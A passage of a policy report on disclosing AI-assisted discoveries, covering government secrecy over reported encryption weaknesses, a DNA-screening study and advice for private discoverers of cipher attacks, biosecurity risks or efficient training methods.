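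*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed the claim that it had asked companies to pause. A request that a company feels unable to refuse can have the same effect as an order, so both accounts could be partly true.

#### Soghoian's criticism

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Soghoian (2026) argues that the government has told people to hurry without telling them what is wrong. NIST named no algorithms in its statement of 3 December. It expressed confidence after assessing "the recent research results reported by Anthropic", which appear to be the published lattice papers, and doesn't seem to have addressed the private disclosures. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know more have had to promise secrecy, and if they spoke they would lose access to information about the biggest event in their field.

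Rumours spread in the absence of details. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said that his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said that people were reading too much into the warnings. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, suspected from the NSA's guidance that the discovery was an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one of these curves was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

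In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian worries most about a rushed upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline.

Soghoian also distrusts the NSA as a messenger, because it spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones and can benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. Only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and would rather have NIST speak for the government. That proposal is awkward because, as Soghoian acknowledges, the NSA has so far been the most useful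 source of technical information.

The NSA told people to move to stronger encryption, which counts against the worst suspicion, that it wanted to keep exploiting the weakness. An agency with that aim would have a reason to say nothing. The NSA could still benefit from the delay, because it can read old messages it has stored and messages from anyone who is slow to switch.

#### The case for secrecy

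The companies and the government have a strong reason to withhold the methods. Most organisations can't replace their encryption within months, and anyone who obtained a working method could decrypt messages they had already collected. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that code-breaking is a "huge national security issue" and that the government is right to decide who sees what and when. A private company is also poorly placed to judge which foreign governments could exploit a discovery.

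The case for hiding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker. A name would show attackers where to look, and AI agents can turn a slight hint into a working attack on software. But in its guidance, the NSA already tells operators of national security systems to find and remove several methods that the government doesn't approve, including some that protect websites and sign software. The NSA doesn't say that any of them is broken. Valsorda still drew a conclusion from the guidance, and a foreign intelligence service can do the same. A small company with ten systems to upgrade doesn't know which to upgrade first. Confirming the names would probably help that company more than it would help a capable attacker.

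Stopping the research is the hardest part to defend. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think the controls would harm national security. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

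A short pause could still be justified if a company's own systems were too insecure to hold the results. The companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models. A pause to improve security should end when the improvements are finished, but requiring security clearances could permanently exclude many of the foreign experts American AI companies employ.

### Choosing between the three approaches

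| | Lattice results | DNA-screening study | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the details first | Outside cryptographers and the US government | Screening companies, then government agencies and biosecurity experts | The US government and a few others |
| What the public received | The papers and an outside assessment | The finding and a general account of the repair | A warning to change encryption |
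| What remains restricted | Nothing in the papers | Sensitive data and code, except for approved researchers | The methods, the dates and the names of the algorithms |
| Main risk | Attackers improve the method | Legitimate researchers wait or get refused | Nobody outside can check the danger or set priorities |

The right choice depends mostly on what an attacker could do with the details today. Nobody can use the lattice attack, so publishing it was fairly safe. The DNA data could help a skilled person but is also useful to many defenders, so an application process is worthwhile. A working attack on encryption that most of the internet still uses would justify withholding the method for years.

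Outsiders can review weaknesses without publishing them. The government could ask a group like CIRG to study the undisclosed weaknesses in confidence and publish only its conclusions about how serious they are, which systems are most exposed and how quickly to act. Readers would still have to trust the group, but its members would have less to gain from secrecy than a code-breaking agency does.

### What a private discoverer can do

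Everyone in these cases had contacts. Anthropic could get cryptographers to assess its papers within two weeks, and Microsoft's researchers could call the heads of DNA companies. A private person with the same finding has no comparable procedure to follow and may struggle to get a reply.

#### A weakness in a cipher

A discoverer with a working attack can prove it without revealing the method, by solving puzzles like those that one expert sent Allan Brooks.

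This test doesn't work for a theoretical attack like the one on lattices, which is too slow to run, so somebody has to read the argument. If a proof checker such as Lean has accepted a version of it, the reader has a lot less work to do, but must still confirm that it proves the right statement. The argument should come with an estimate of how much computation the attack would need against a real standard, since the lattice case shows that a striking theorem can be far from a practical danger.

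The discoverer should tell the body responsible for the standard and one established cryptographer who agrees to keep the details confidential. CIRG's members are a natural choice because they have done this before.

Discoverers who worry about losing credit can publicly post a hash of their write-up, a short string that identifies the document, without describing the subject. They can later show that the document matches the hash.

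Telling a government may limit the discoverer's own freedom to publish. One of Reuters' sources said that some cryptographers from outside the United States could have their work classified and lose access to it themselves. A discoverer should therefore talk to a lawyer before handing over the full method, and ask the agency in writing what restrictions it would impose.

#### A danger in biology

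As Millett advises, someone who finds a way around DNA screening should tell the makers of the screening software. IBBIS is also worth approaching because it works with those companies and already stores sensitive data. The discoverer should not order any DNA to prove that the method works. Horvitz's team persuaded the companies to act by showing that the screening failed, and it did so without making any proteins.

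Someone who discovers a new way to make a toxin should report it to CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute. If neither replies, they can try a biosecurity organisation, but they should never publish the method.

#### A method that makes models much more capable

Disclosure procedures are least developed for discoveries about how to train AI. Suppose a student finds a change to the training process that produces an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power. A training run that cost $100 million would then cost $10 million, and many more organisations could afford it, including some with weak safeguards or none. The change could also exempt some models from regulation. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would no longer cover a model whose training requirement fell from 3 × 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^25.

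This finding doesn't fit existing reporting systems for AI flaws. The method violates no policy, so it isn't a flaw under *FLARE-AI*'s definition. The proposal by O'Brien and colleagues covers models' dual-use capabilities, so it might apply to a model trained with the method, but not to the method alone. There is also nothing to patch. Once the idea is public, every developer can use it, including those who release their models' weights.

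Most claimed improvements will turn out to be small. A new method often looks good because the researcher tuned it more carefully than the old one, or because it helps small models but not large ones. The student should give both methods the same computing budget and amount of tuning, repeat the comparison with different random starting points, and try several model sizes. If the advantage shrinks as the models grow, it probably won't matter at the scale of a leading model.

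An ordinary improvement is worth publishing as usual. Researchers publish such work constantly, and it makes AI cheaper to study as well as to build. The student has more reason to seek advice first if the gain is large and holds up at several model sizes, and the method is simple enough to copy from a one-sentence description. Asking for advice could then give the method away, so the student can share only the measured gain until the adviser has agreed to confidentiality.

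Each possible adviser has drawbacks:

- An AI developer can test the method on a large model, but has an obvious reason to use it and keep it from competitors. It may already know the method, too. Telling a company is therefore closer to handing over an invention than to reporting a danger.
- An independent evaluator such as METR doesn't sell models, but it may lack the computing power for a large test.
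- CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute can consider national security, but a government may also want the method for its own projects, or decide to restrict it.
- A senior academic can often spot a mistake or a known idea within an hour. Few academics know what the leading companies have discovered in private, so they may wrongly think that an old method is new.

The student can reasonably ask the academic first, and then an evaluator or government institute if the result holds up. Before sharing the idea, the student should agree with each adviser on who else may see it, whether the adviser may use it, and when they will discuss publication again. If a careful test shows only a modest gain, the student can publish the paper.
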